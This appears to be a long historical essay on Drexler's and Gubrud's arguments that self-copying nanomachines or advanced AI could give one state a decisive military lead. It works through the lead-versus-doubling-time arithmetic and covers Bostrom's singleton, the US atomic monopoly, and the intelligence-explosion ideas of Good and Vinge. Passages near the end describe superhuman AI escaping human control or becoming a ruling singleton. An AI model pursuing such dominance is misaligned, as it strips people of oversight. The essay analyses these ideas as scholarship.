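Drexler thought the new weapons would suit a state that wanted to rule other countries as well as defeat them. Nuclear weapons can destroy a city, but they cannot occupy territory, and they had failed to suppress guerrilla wars or social unrest. Tiny machines could spy on people, drug them or kill chosen individuals, so he expected both armed and non-violent resistance to fail against a conqueror that had such machines. If he was right, the leading state's threats would also be easier to believe. Few governments would believe a threat to start a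 nuclear war over a minor dispute, but they might well believe a threat to disable a port.

A military build-up lasting only days would have to do without most of the people in an ordinary army, because nobody can train tank crews that fast. Drexler expected AI systems to serve as weapon designers, strategists and fighters, and he thought robots could replace almost any worker. Without such systems, missiles and other weapons that need few people could still be ready quickly, but weapons that need crews would have to wait until people were recruited and trained. The military argument therefore relies partly on AI, which Drexler admitted nobody could firmly predict.

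Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, took the military claim seriously. According to *Nano-tech*, an article on a Stanford University website, he told a 1995 Foresight conference on molecular nanotechnology that military uses of molecular manufacturing had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons to radically change" the world balance of power. He feared that ill-informed officials would restrict the technology and hold back useful commercial work, while anyone who ignored the restrictions gained an "irrevocable advantage". He also said he pictured five clever people from a poor country using it to turn the world upside down.

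Jeremiah's rank gave the idea some weight, but he was predicting the effects of a machine that nobody had built. Later analysts were more guarded. Margaret Kosal, in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, repeats the comparison with nuclear weapons in nearly the same words but writes that "proponents assert" it.

### How much a lead is worth

Drexler observed that a country could once fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance. With swift replicators or advanced AI, he wrote, "a lag of a single day could be fatal." Whether that is true depends on how the lag compares with the time a stock of machines takes to double.

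Suppose that two powers each start with one replicator and that each stock doubles in a time T. The leader starts earlier by a time L. When the leader has been copying for a time t, it has 2<sup>t/T</sup> machines and the follower has 2<sup>(t−L)/T</sup>. Dividing the first number by the second gives

force ratio = 2<sup>L/T</sup>

The elapsed time t cancels out, so the ratio stays the same as long as both sides keep doubling, although the absolute gap keeps widening. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland put the same rule in words in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a draft paper for another Foresight conference. He wrote that each lost generation of replicators would roughly correspond to a two-to-one disadvantage in force.

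Three cases show how much the result can vary:

- **A lead of ten generations, each lasting 1,000 seconds.** The lead is 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes. The ratio is 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000 to 1.
- **A three-month lead with a doubling time of one month.** The ratio is 2<sup>3</sup>, or 8 to 1.
- **A three-month lead with a doubling time of one year.** The ratio is 2<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 1.2 to 1.

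A lead of less than three hours in the first case is worth far more than a three-month lead in the others. A ratio of 1.2 to 1 would hardly encourage a government to start a war, since rival armies often differ by more than that.

Drexler's single day can be tested in the same way. A day's lead gives a ratio of about 17 million to 1 if the doubling time is one hour, and 2 to 1 if it is one day. At 1,000 seconds the formula gives about 10<sup>26</sup> to 1, but the leader would run short of power long before reaching that ratio. It could still have something like a thousand tons of machinery by the time the follower built its first replicator. His warning is therefore reasonable if copying takes minutes or a few hours, but not if it takes days.

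The table gives the lead that a power would need for a large advantage at different doubling times.

| Doubling time | Lead needed for 10 to 1 | Lead needed for 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 55 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 1 hour | 3.3 hours | 10 hours |
| 1 day | 3.3 days | 10 days |
| 1 month | 3.3 months | 10 months |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 10 years |

These ratios count only the new machines, and at first there are very few of them. A leader with a gram of replicators has a thousand times as much as a rival with a milligram, but neither could fight with so little. Until the new machinery can outfight existing armies, military strength still depends on those armies. If copying took a month, even the first ton would be more than five years away, and the rival could use that time to build conventional weapons or attack first.

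The formula also assumes that both sides copy equally fast, which Gubrud thought unrealistic. A modest difference in speed can cancel a head start before either side has enough machinery to use. Suppose the leader has a head start of ten generations and its replicators take 1,000 seconds to copy themselves, while the follower's take only 800. After 50,000 seconds, or just under 14 hours, the leader has doubled its stock 50 times. The follower has done the same in only 40,000 seconds of copying. Each side then has roughly 20 grams of machinery, and from that point the follower pulls ahead.

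### What happens when growth reaches a limit

Gubrud described a build-up in which replicators copy themselves about every fifteen minutes for a matter of hours, until they run short of raw material or energy. They then make a second set of production machines, which make the weapons. He thought the whole build-up might take as little as a day, though early systems would be slower and might need vats of fluid, special raw materials and more energy. Freitas's energy figures suggest that power would be the first limit for most countries, once they had around a thousand tons of machines.

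When the leader reaches its limit, its stock of machinery stops growing while the follower's keeps doubling. If both sides can support the same amount of machinery, the leader's advantage then halves with every doubling time until the two are equal. With a lead of ten 1,000-second generations, the advantage starts at about 1,000 to 1 and falls to 32 to 1 after five more generations. The two sides are equal after ten, less than three hours after the leader reached its limit.

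The leader's advantage thus lasts for the length of its lead, L, starting when the leader reaches its limit. A three-month lead gives a three-month advantage whether the machines double every fifteen minutes or every month. The doubling time affects how far ahead the leader is during that period. If the machines double every fifteen minutes, the leader has its full stock while the rival has almost nothing until the last day or so. If they double every month, the leader is only eight times stronger at the start.

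A fixed power supply gives a similar result because it limits how much each side can add per day. Suppose each side has one gigawatt, enough for about 860 tons of machinery a day, and the leader starts one day earlier. Two days after the leader starts, it has twice as much machinery as its rival. After ten days it has only about 11 percent more, although it is still 860 tons ahead.

Testing weapons and moving them into place would delay both sides, so these tasks need not shorten the time the leader stays ahead. But a government with a one-day lead would lose its chance to attack while ahead if it took a week to decide.

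The leader can prolong its advantage only by acting before its rival catches up. It could destroy the rival's assemblers. If replacing them took a year, the window would last about a year longer. Or it could seize resources, which would permanently raise the limit on how much machinery it can support. Suppose two powers each control a quarter of the available raw material and energy, and nobody controls the remaining half. If the leader takes all of that half during its window, it will hold three quarters of the total and can support three times as much machinery as its rival indefinitely. Gubrud expected competitors to fight over the oceans and space for this kind of reason, unless they had already agreed how to divide them.

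### Why Gubrud thought a decisive lead unlikely

Gubrud accepted that a country far enough ahead in molecular manufacturing could disarm every rival, perhaps with few casualties if nobody used nuclear weapons. He doubted that any country would get that far ahead.

He expected a serious programme to cost billions of dollars, because practical molecular manufacturing would be enormously more complicated than anything chemists had made. The United States would have to spend heavily to get even a few years ahead of its closest rivals. Without a threat like the one that prompted the atomic bomb project, he thought sceptics would keep budgets down and research would have to pay for itself through useful products. The industry would then probably develop in several countries at once.

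Gubrud expected governments to start racing once assemblers seemed within reach of perhaps a five-year effort. The United States, Japan and Europe would lead, and countries such as Russia, China, India and Israel would join in. Because being slightly later would cost much less than being early, even countries that could not afford a crash programme might be close behind. He did not rule out a winner, but wrote that a country that succeeded through an all-out effort would have "at most a few years" to decide whether to impose its own world order or face armed rivals.

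Gubrud also thought that nuclear weapons would deter attacks until molecular machinery had become very refined. Superior numbers do little for a leader unless it can stop nearly all of a rival's warheads. If the rival fires 2,000 warheads and the leader's defence destroys 99 percent, 20 still get through, and the leader might lose its largest cities even if it were a thousand times stronger in every other kind of weapon.

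Advanced molecular manufacturing could eventually weaken this deterrent, as Gubrud explained. Assembler-built machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population, possibly within days. Factories could make almost any number of interceptors. Sabotage devices as small as insects could slip into another country and disable its nuclear weapons all at once. A country that detected them would have to decide whether they were for spying or part of an attack already under way.

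A nuclear power that fell behind could respond by building more warheads and hiding them better. Gubrud noted that countries had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and thought that states such as China and India could each have tens of thousands within about a decade. He added that radiation might be especially damaging to molecular machines, so a defender could use highly radioactive material against them. But building that many warheads would take far longer than a window of days or months, so the extra warheads would help only a country that began building them well before the breakthrough.

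Politics might also hold back the country in the lead. Gubrud doubted that politicians would dare to attack a country with a large nuclear arsenal, and thought a democracy would probably reject an unprovoked war even against a large country that had lost its nuclear weapons. That is less reassuring if a dictatorship has the lead, and Drexler considered an oppressive state with the lead one of the main dangers.

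Gubrud distrusted scenarios in which one side's new weapons work perfectly and the enemy never adapts. American planners had drawn confidence from the 1991 war against Iraq, but Iraq was outnumbered, a generation behind in technology, and without allies. Its defeat did not show how the same weapons would perform against an equal. This doubt applies even more strongly to weapons designed before the assembler breakthrough, because the leader would use up some of its lead testing them.

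### Why rivals might strike first

The lack of a clear winner worried Gubrud. He expected an arms race between rough equals, in which each side would have strong reasons to attack first.

Gubrud used two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if a country can gain a significant advantage by surging ahead of its competitor. A crisis is unstable if a country can gain such an advantage by moving first, for instance by sending its forces forward or attacking. Gubrud thought self-copying factories would virtually guarantee an unstable arms race between equal powers. If copying took fifteen minutes, a government that needed two and a half hours to notice a rival's build-up and order its own would start ten generations behind. He thought a lead of only a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack.

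The pressure could be worse for a country that knew it was weaker. It might begin building in secret to get an early lead and then feel forced to use that lead before losing it. An established power that saw a competitor growing quickly might attack while it was still ahead.

Crises would be most dangerous at sea and in space, where opposing forces mix. If both sides built up to the limit of their resources, huge numbers of miniature weapons would share the oceans and nearby orbits, each close to an enemy. An attacker could order all its weapons to fire at the same instant. Warnings could travel no faster than light, so many of the victim's weapons would be destroyed before a warning reached them. As the number of weapons grew, enemies would be closer together and have less time to react. Submarines had helped keep the nuclear balance stable by hiding in the ocean, but so many sensors would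 make hiding impossible.

The sea battle is the most speculative part of Gubrud's paper. It requires far more machinery than a sudden build-up could produce on existing power supplies. If building that much machinery took months, governments would have time to negotiate, but each would also have time to consider attacking before the balance got worse.

Gubrud drew his historical evidence from the years between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. During the 1950s, American forces stood ready for a massive first strike. When long-range missiles arrived at the end of the decade, planners had to assume that an attack might destroy their bases with only minutes of warning. Gubrud thought this explained why the United States risked so much to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. The period supports his claim that rapid changes in weapons can make rivals more nervous,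 but it also ended without nuclear war, and both sides later accepted that neither could win one.

Drexler had worried about similar pressures in 1986. He doubted that the democracies could keep a major programme secret, because too many people would work on it for too many years. The Soviet leadership would find out, might suspect that the programme was about to produce a decisive weapon, and could attack while it still had the chance. He did not expect equal power to bring safety either. He compared equal assembler powers to two frightened gunmen with their weapons drawn, where whoever fires first can remove the threat from the other.

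The Japanese scenario in *Unbounding the Future* (1991) develops this fear. The three powers have been at peace with one another for years, and none is especially hostile. But their military planners prepare for what other countries could do, whatever those countries say they intend. In war games, the strategists keep finding ways for a technologically superior power to make a "safe, preemptive move" against all its opponents at once. Some of these moves would not kill anyone.

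The strategists conclude that defences are possible in principle, "but not in time." Drexler gave a reason to expect this in 1986, when he wrote that dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than systems to stop them, much as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. But a superior power could defend itself well against older weapons. The strategists think even a leak-proof missile shield looks practical for a country with a thousandfold cost advantage in building military equipment, which could buy for $1 billion what would cost its rivals $1 trillion. If that country could stop nearly every warhead, Gubrud's argument from nuclear deterrence would be much weaker.

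The story breaks off with negotiations and weapons development advancing at about the same pace. Its war games are invented, so they cannot establish that a safe first move exists, but the story shows how allies could drift into an arms race without any of them wanting a war.

### Where Drexler and Gubrud part

Drexler and Gubrud agreed that a short lead could become decisive and that a stand-off between equals would be dangerous. They disagreed about whether one power would be far ahead before its rivals had assemblers. In 1986 Drexler thought the leading force would probably gain "a temporary but overwhelming military advantage" before an open arms race could begin. Gubrud expected several powers to acquire the technology at about the same time. The 1991 story is closer to Gubrud's view, with three powers racing one another and no clear winner.

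One country could gain an overwhelming lead even if two countries built their first assemblers at nearly the same time. If copying takes 1,000 seconds, a 30-day gap is about 2,600 generations, and the first country would reach the limits of its power supply weeks before the second had a single machine. For Gubrud to be right, either the early machines must copy slowly, so that several countries have large stocks before copying becomes fast, or the leader must choose not to use its advantage. He argued that early systems would be slow and demanding, and that nuclear weapons and domestic politics would restrain whoever was ahead.

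In Drexler's main scenario, the lead is the time between the first assembler and the second, which depends on research and could be months or years. Once several powers have fast-copying machines, as in Gubrud's arms race, the lead that matters is the time between one government's decision to mass-produce weapons and its rival's response. That depends on spies, satellites and how quickly leaders decide, and it could be only hours. The formula applies to both leads. A country slightly behind in research could therefore still win the arms race by starting its build-up first.

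Both men mostly assumed the competitors were states, each acting as a unit. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, warns that the technology could also arm rival groups within a country, leading to repeated coups or civil wars. The group that controlled a country's first assemblers might use its lead against its own government before threatening anyone abroad.

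Drexler and Gubrud also disagreed about how easily countries could check on one another. Drexler thought ordinary inspection would fail because microscopic replicators, unlike reactors and nuclear weapons systems, are too small for inspectors to find, and any laboratory might be close to a breakthrough. Gubrud was more concerned with the mass of weapons that would follow, and he thought countries could verify one another's restraint if they allowed monitoring on their own territory. The power needed for a rapid build-up supports his view, since inspectors could look for it even if they had missed the laboratory that built the first assembler.

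## What the leader was expected to do, and the idea of a singleton

Drexler predicted that if the first government with assemblers could not be sure of winning an arms race, it would probably use its temporary strength to "ensure that no opponents are allowed to catch up". He gave no details of how it would do this, but his own plan for surviving the breakthrough depended on the prediction coming true.

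### How the leader could buy time

In chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler asked readers to imagine that they set policy for the leading force and meant well. Their main problem would be timing, because the threat of hostile replicators would exist before a defence that only assemblers could build. A dangerous period would follow the breakthrough however well the leader prepared, and Drexler proposed several ways to get through it.

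He considered accidents the easier danger to guard against. The leader could keep replicators behind several walls or in laboratories in space. It could also give them a counter that stops them after a set number of copies, or make them dependent on a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. Stopping people from stealing assemblers or developing their own would be harder, because people can think.

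He proposed that the leader give everyone *limited assemblers*, which could make houses, cars and computers but nothing outside their programming. These assemblers would copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all, and nobody could reprogram them without special tools that only assemblers can build. People who already had cheap goods would have little economic reason to develop assemblers independently.

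Scientists and engineers would still need machines they could program freely, so Drexler imagined a sealed, thumb-sized laboratory that plugs into a home computer. The user moves a simulated arm on the screen with a joystick, and a real arm inside the laboratory makes the same movements. The working space is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. It is surrounded by layers of sensors and diamond, and by a charge that burns the contents if anyone tries to break in. Only information can leave the laboratory. After a public safety review, people could program limited assemblers to make the new designs outside.

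The leader could also destroy the records of how it made its first assemblers. The protein machines used to build them would be obsolete by then, so it would lose nothing by erasing their designs. It might also divide the work so that nobody knew more than a small part. Drexler did not expect the secrecy to last long, because the desire for power would drive others to try until somebody succeeded. Only "detailed, universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could prevent that indefinitely, and he thought the policing would be about as dangerous as what it prevented.

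### Why active shields needed a lead

The leader would use the time to build *active shields*, automated defences that would act somewhat like white blood cells and fight dangerous replicators of every kind. Drexler wanted engineers, hobbyists and design programs to develop them through contests inside sealed laboratories, where some would design threats and others defences. EURISKO had evolved its fleets in much the same way. The best designs would then be tested in Earthlike surroundings in space.

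His evidence that shields could work came mostly from biology. After a billion years of conflict, living things still defend themselves successfully against viruses and bacteria. Defenders have prepared positions, local knowledge and stored resources, and he saw no reason why assemblers would take these advantages away. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a species' defences can kill off an epidemic too late to save a third of its members and still preserve the species, while no government could accept such losses from a shield.

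The lead matters because it determines what the shields must withstand. Drexler admitted that the outcome of an open-ended arms race between assembler powers would be hard to predict. If the leader had already kept its rivals from catching up, its shields would never face an attack backed by "half a continent or half a solar system". They would only have to stop what somebody could build in secret inside the protected territory.

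With automated engineers as fast as Drexler expected, one year's work would put a million years' worth of design into the shields. But this also relies on keeping rivals out. A rival that got equally fast systems six months later could do half a million years' worth of design by the same date, and could use it to develop weapons, which are simpler to design than shields. Active shields could help a leader keep its lead, but the leader would first have to secure that lead in some other way.

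### The strategies Drexler compared

In chapter 12, Drexler considered world conquest and rejected it, along with most of the other obvious policies. A reader who stopped at the end of chapter 11 might think he advocated conquest.

Individuals could refuse dangerous research, but others would continue it. A popular movement could ban the research in a city, a country or an alliance, but only where the people hold power. A successful ban in the democracies would therefore give the lead to a more repressive state. Drexler saw some sense in unilateral nuclear disarmament but none in giving up assemblers, because he expected a conqueror with assemblers to overcome all resistance. He also feared that campaigns for local bans would waste activists' energy and alienate researchers who shared their concerns.

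He found a verifiable worldwide ban more promising but doubted that governments could agree on one. Nuclear weapons differ from other technology because they need certain rare isotopes. But biochemistry leads to assemblers in small steps, and ordinary computing leads to AI in the same way. Each step brings medical, military or economic benefits, so negotiators would have no natural place to draw the line. He also thought software would be as hard for inspectors to find as microscopic replicators.

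Enforcing a ban by war would be worse. One power would have to conquer and occupy hostile countries with nuclear weapons. It would then have to give up the same research itself and watch the whole world forever. If its attention lapsed, somebody would build a threat in secret, and there would be no shields because the ban had stopped open work on them. Drexler concluded that the democracies "cannot win safety through a strategy of conquest and research suppression".

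If the democracies instead raced ahead alone, the Soviet Union might find out and attack while it still could. Drexler treated this risk as a reason for the leader to look harmless, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use a similar fear to deter states from seeking sole dominance in AI at all. In the arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for such dominance with preventive sabotage.

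A balance of power had kept some measure of peace for four decades, but Drexler thought that assemblers would make even short delays too dangerous for that balance to last. He thought better of cooperative development, in which the democracies and the Soviet bloc would share their tools and information. He argued that this might be easier to negotiate than arms control, though it sounds harder. Arms negotiators try to hold each other back and argue over the meaning of words, while engineers on a joint project share a goal and the language of mathematics and diagrams. The Americans and Soviets had already flown a joint space mission in the 1970s. Verifying limits on assemblers would also require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories constantly, a relationship as close as full cooperation.

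He objected that cooperation could leave both sides with fearsome weapons and no defence. An agreement between two blocs would also do nothing about other countries, hobbyists or accidents.

Drexler concluded that the democracies should keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", because a government that expected to lose the race might panic. They should use the lead to build active shields, under institutions that were as open as possible and whose aims would be hard to change. They should invite the Soviet Union to take part, though he thought they could manage without it. They should also avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory.

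To show that a defence need not threaten anyone, he described a shield against nuclear missiles that might not require assemblers. Weapons in space, guided by sensors, would fire automatically at any massive flight of missiles, whoever had launched it. No general would command the system from day to day, and it would ignore small launches, so nobody could use it to blockade space. Other countries could inspect its key parts. He was not sure it was practical. Even if it were, other countries would have to believe that the builders had left no hidden override. A shield that stopped both sides' missiles equally would also favour whichever side had the stronger conventional forces.

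Drexler never fully reconciled two requirements of his plan, that the leader keep its rivals from catching up and that it not threaten their control at home. A rival would build its assemblers on its own territory, in a laboratory that he thought inspectors could not find. To stop it, the leader would need either the rival's consent or machines inside the rival's territory, and few governments would regard such machines as harmless. *Coercive Cooperation*, a much later essay in Drexler's newsletter *AI Prospects*, also seeks a defence that lets rivals feel secure. It proposes that states rely on capabilities they can verify instead of on trust, and it names institutional inertia as one obstacle to this.

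### Bostrom's singleton

On 8 September 1998 Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, told a mailing list that he had defined a singleton as a power that "does not face any external competition" and is limited only by physical nature and by standards it sets for itself. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent singleton would form in the "non-distant future". He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, who had associated him with a "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom pointed out that a singleton could choose to allow ruthless competition inside itself.

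In November Bostrom wrote that he was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton. As he described it, a singleton could contain many independent minds, and the idea had more to do with global efficiency than with being a single mind. The economist Robin Hanson had described a race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up resources that all of them might have shared, and a singleton would not permit such waste. It could pursue almost any goal, including letting everyone live as they liked without coercion. Peter McCluskey (1998) replied that the right name for this was "noncoercive world government", and that the phrase probably sounded odd because Bostrom's wishes were hard to satisfy together.

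Bostrom (2005) turned these remarks into a short paper, *What is a Singleton?*, which a philosophy journal published in 2006. He now defined a singleton as a world order headed by a single agency with two powers. The agency must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it must have effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

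The definition covers very different arrangements. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. The machine might enforce a few background rules and otherwise go almost unnoticed. A moral code could count if its followers gave one another preferential treatment, so that everyone else found it worthwhile to join. Separate cultures could also form a singleton if they all came to hold the same basic values.

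Bostrom thought singletons could be good, bad or neutral. Any of them could solve problems that a world of independent states fails to solve, such as arms races. But he also wrote that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." A bad singleton would not face the pressures that limit the damage a bad government does today. People can leave a badly run country, more successful neighbours can overtake or invade it, and ideas can reach it from abroad.

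By then Bostrom's forecast was more cautious. He now said only that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, and thought this more likely than not. He cited the long growth of human societies from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. Recent history fits that trend less well, since the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom also expected some technologies, such as surveillance and reliable lie detection, to help a singleton form, and thought cryptography might make it harder.

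Two passages in the paper describe molecular nanotechnology as a source of decisive advantage. In one, a state, a small group or an individual uses it, or superintelligence, to harm everyone else or to take an enormous share of resources. Bostrom wrote that a singleton created beforehand might avert this danger, although he noted that the winner might itself become a singleton. In the other, an agency with a "decisive lead through a technological breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology" could use that lead to stop others from catching up.

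### What the two ideas share and what Bostrom borrowed

The leading force is whoever wins a race, while a singleton is a possible state of the whole world. The table lists the main differences.

| Point of comparison | Drexler's leading force | Bostrom's singleton |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | The organisation or government that first develops assemblers | A world order with one agency at the top |
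| How it comes about | Through a lead in technology | Through a lead in technology, an agreement, shared values or a self-enforcing moral code |
| Position of rivals | They exist but probably cannot catch up | None can threaten it |
| How long it lasts | Long enough to build shields, which then give permanent protection | Possibly for ever |
| Its author's attitude | The power is unavoidable and needs checks and balances | It may be good or bad, and will probably form eventually |

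A leading force would become a singleton if it shut out every rival and could keep doing so. Drexler's preferred outcome is harder to classify. If one set of institutions ran shields that nobody could defeat, it would have the first of Bostrom's two powers, the ability to prevent any threat to itself. But Drexler wanted other governments to keep control of their own territory, and they could presumably still raise their own taxes, so the institutions might lack the second power.

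Bostrom clearly took at least one route to a singleton, the one through an assembler breakthrough, from the earlier debate. In his footnote to the sentence about a decisive lead, he cites only *Engines of Creation*. His next sentence, about preventing other agencies from catching up, repeats Drexler's prediction in nearly the same words. He also cites Gubrud on the danger of arms races with nanotechnology.

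The evidence does not show that Bostrom took the general concept from Drexler's work. Neither of the 1998 messages mentions Drexler. The September message is part of a discussion of the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and the November one relies on Hanson's work on space colonisation. But two short emails are weak evidence of independence, and Bostrom knew the earlier work. *What is Transhumanism?*, an essay on his website, credits Drexler as the first person to analyse in detail whether a practically universal assembler was physically possible. The subject had become AI by the time Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about singletons in 2008 and Bostrom returned to the decisive lead in his 2014 book on superintelligence.

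### The American atomic monopoly

The United States once had a lead of roughly the kind Drexler described. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until 29 August 1949. If a country with a decisive weapon can be expected to stop its rivals from getting one, we would expect the American government to have tried during those four years.

Some people urged the United States to use its atomic lead to attack or threaten rivals. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unreliable country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. John von Neumann, who had worked out the theory of self-copying machines, was also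 known for wanting to attack early. President Truman never adopted the idea. In April 1950, after the Soviet test, his advisers considered and rejected preventive war in the policy paper NSC-68. They doubted that atomic attacks alone would make the Soviet Union surrender, and thought that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

The small number of bombs helps to explain the restraint. According to figures the US government later declassified, it had nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. A team of several dozen people needed about two days to assemble each one. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent without defeating it. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. The United States had reduced its forces from about 12 million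 people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

From 1946 to 1949 the stockpile doubled every eight or nine months on average. Replicators that copied themselves every 1,000 seconds would multiply by the same total factor in a little over an hour, so a leader that had them would not spend four years unsure whether it was strong enough.

The American government tried to control the bomb by agreement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The plan grew out of an earlier American report that separated dangerous work from safe work, which countries could do for themselves. Drexler made a similar distinction with his sealed laboratories and limited assemblers.

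The talks failed over who would go first. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed at the start and refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. A leading force that offered to share control of assemblers would meet the same difficulty, because its rivals would have to accept inspection while it still held all the weapons.

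Denying others the means to build a bomb worked only for a while. The American and British governments had bought up as much of the world's uranium as they could, but the Soviet Union found supplies in East Germany, in Czechoslovakia and on its own territory. In 1946 Congress restricted the sharing of atomic secrets, even with Britain, but by then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb copied it closely. Groves had divided the work so that most people knew only their own part, the precaution Drexler later suggested for assemblers.

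The monopoly is a single case, involving a democracy that was tired of war and unsure of winning another. It counts against the idea that a leader will always use force to stay ahead. It is weaker evidence about a leader with assemblers, which might be able to disarm its rivals quickly and with few deaths. It may be most useful as evidence that a leader can misjudge how long its lead will last. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in 1953. A government that believes it has four years left can put off a decision until its lead is gone.

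### The danger from the leader and Gubrud's alternative

Drexler accepted that the breakthroughs would bring "a concentration of power greater than any in history". He thought people could limit its abuse by extending the institutions of liberal democracy, such as representative government, free speech and the rule of law. He pointed out that democratic governments can already destroy continents and imprison their citizens, and that people live with this because those governments are "fairly tame and stable". He expected more trouble from their incompetence and sloth than from evil.

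Assemblers and advanced AI could remove one limit on a government's power, its need for people's cooperation. A president who tries to seize power today needs soldiers to obey and workers to keep the country running, and both can refuse. Drexler saw the danger in dictatorships, and warned in his next chapter that totalitarian states needing "neither workers nor soldiers" might discard most of their people. An elected government with the same machines could also do without its citizens' cooperation. Courts and elections would then restrain it only as long as the people who controlled the machines chose to comply.

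Gubrud thought a decisive lead was unlikely, and he wanted to avoid having a leader at all. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* he called for an integrated international security system, "in effect a single global regime". He was wary of a world government because it could become a global tyranny, so he proposed that countries agree on common laws and norms, accept intrusive inspection and cooperate militarily, while keeping their own laws and customs at home.

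Gubrud wanted governments to start long before anyone had an assembler. He thought they should ban weapons in orbit and ground-based weapons that target objects in space, settle who owns the resources of the oceans and space while those resources were still too hard to reach to be worth fighting over, and finish nuclear disarmament. He knew that disarmament was in tension with his own argument that nuclear weapons might stabilise a confrontation, but he thought it inexcusable to leave civilisation exposed to them when the nuclear powers had so little to fight about.

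He acknowledged that a weak agreement would probably collapse in a serious crisis, because countries would withdraw as soon as others threatened them with force. Governments would therefore need to build a strong agreement in peacetime. He also acknowledged that this would be difficult, because arms control has no natural supporters apart from a public that fears war, and the public fears war least when the chances of agreement are best.

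Fast copying would also make such a system hard to enforce. A member that expelled its inspectors might have a large force within days, so the others would need forces ready to stop it or the ability to build them just as quickly. If the members kept their own forces, enough of them would have to agree to act within days or even hours. If the regime commanded the forces and no member could resist, the regime would have the first of the two powers in Bostrom's definition of a singleton, and the members would have to trust whoever ran it.

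## How the argument reached artificial intelligence, 1986 to 2003

Drexler himself applied the strategic argument to AI in *Engines of Creation*, the same book in which he applied it to assemblers. He wrote that AI systems able to build better AI systems would allow "an explosion of capability", and he warned that a lag of a single day could be fatal with advanced AI as well as with replicators.

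Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, also connected the two technologies in his foreword to Drexler's book. He imagined engineers assembling trillions of molecule-sized processors into intelligent machines. He thought that, among earlier inventions, only language and writing were comparable to AI in their effect on how people think.

Drexler's 1986 book therefore contained both versions of the argument, but he had worked out the AI version much less fully. He had calculated how long a replicator would take to copy itself. For AI, he had estimated how fast a brain-like machine might think, but not how long it would need to design a better one.

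### Good and Vinge

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, before Drexler's book. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", words that Robin Hanson quotes in his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998). Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

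Good could not have taken this from Drexler, who published *Engines of Creation* 21 years later. Good's argument also implies little about speed, since the reasoning would be the same whether each new design took a week or ten years.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, added the idea of rapid change to the argument. He called the arrival of superhuman intelligence "the singularity", a point beyond which people could no longer foresee events. The earliest example of the word in this sense in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is from his 1983 article in the magazine *Omni*, three years before Drexler's book. In a 1993 essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and wondered what would happen "a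 month or two (or a day or two)" later.

In that essay, which is online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that a machine like Good's would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. In Drexler's scenario a government owns the assemblers and gives them orders, whereas the people who build the first superhuman machine in Vinge's scenario may have no more control over what follows than anyone else.

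Vinge's 1993 essay discusses Drexler's suggestion that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely, which Vinge thought impractical. His 1983 article makes it very likely that he reached his main idea independently, but he had read Drexler by the time he wrote the better-known 1993 version.

### Gubrud's pairing of assemblers and AI

In the 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud treated "assembler-based nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence" as developments that would each upset the military balance. The paper contains one of the earliest known uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence", now a common name for AI with broad human-level abilities. On assemblers, Gubrud cited Drexler's 1986 and 1992 books.

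AI had a limited role in his argument, which did not rely on machines that redesign themselves. He argued that a confrontation between equals would become unstable if either side had self-replicating factories "or any military production system fully automated by advanced artificial intelligence". Either technology would make weapons cheap, so a country's strength would depend mainly on its technology and then on its natural resources.

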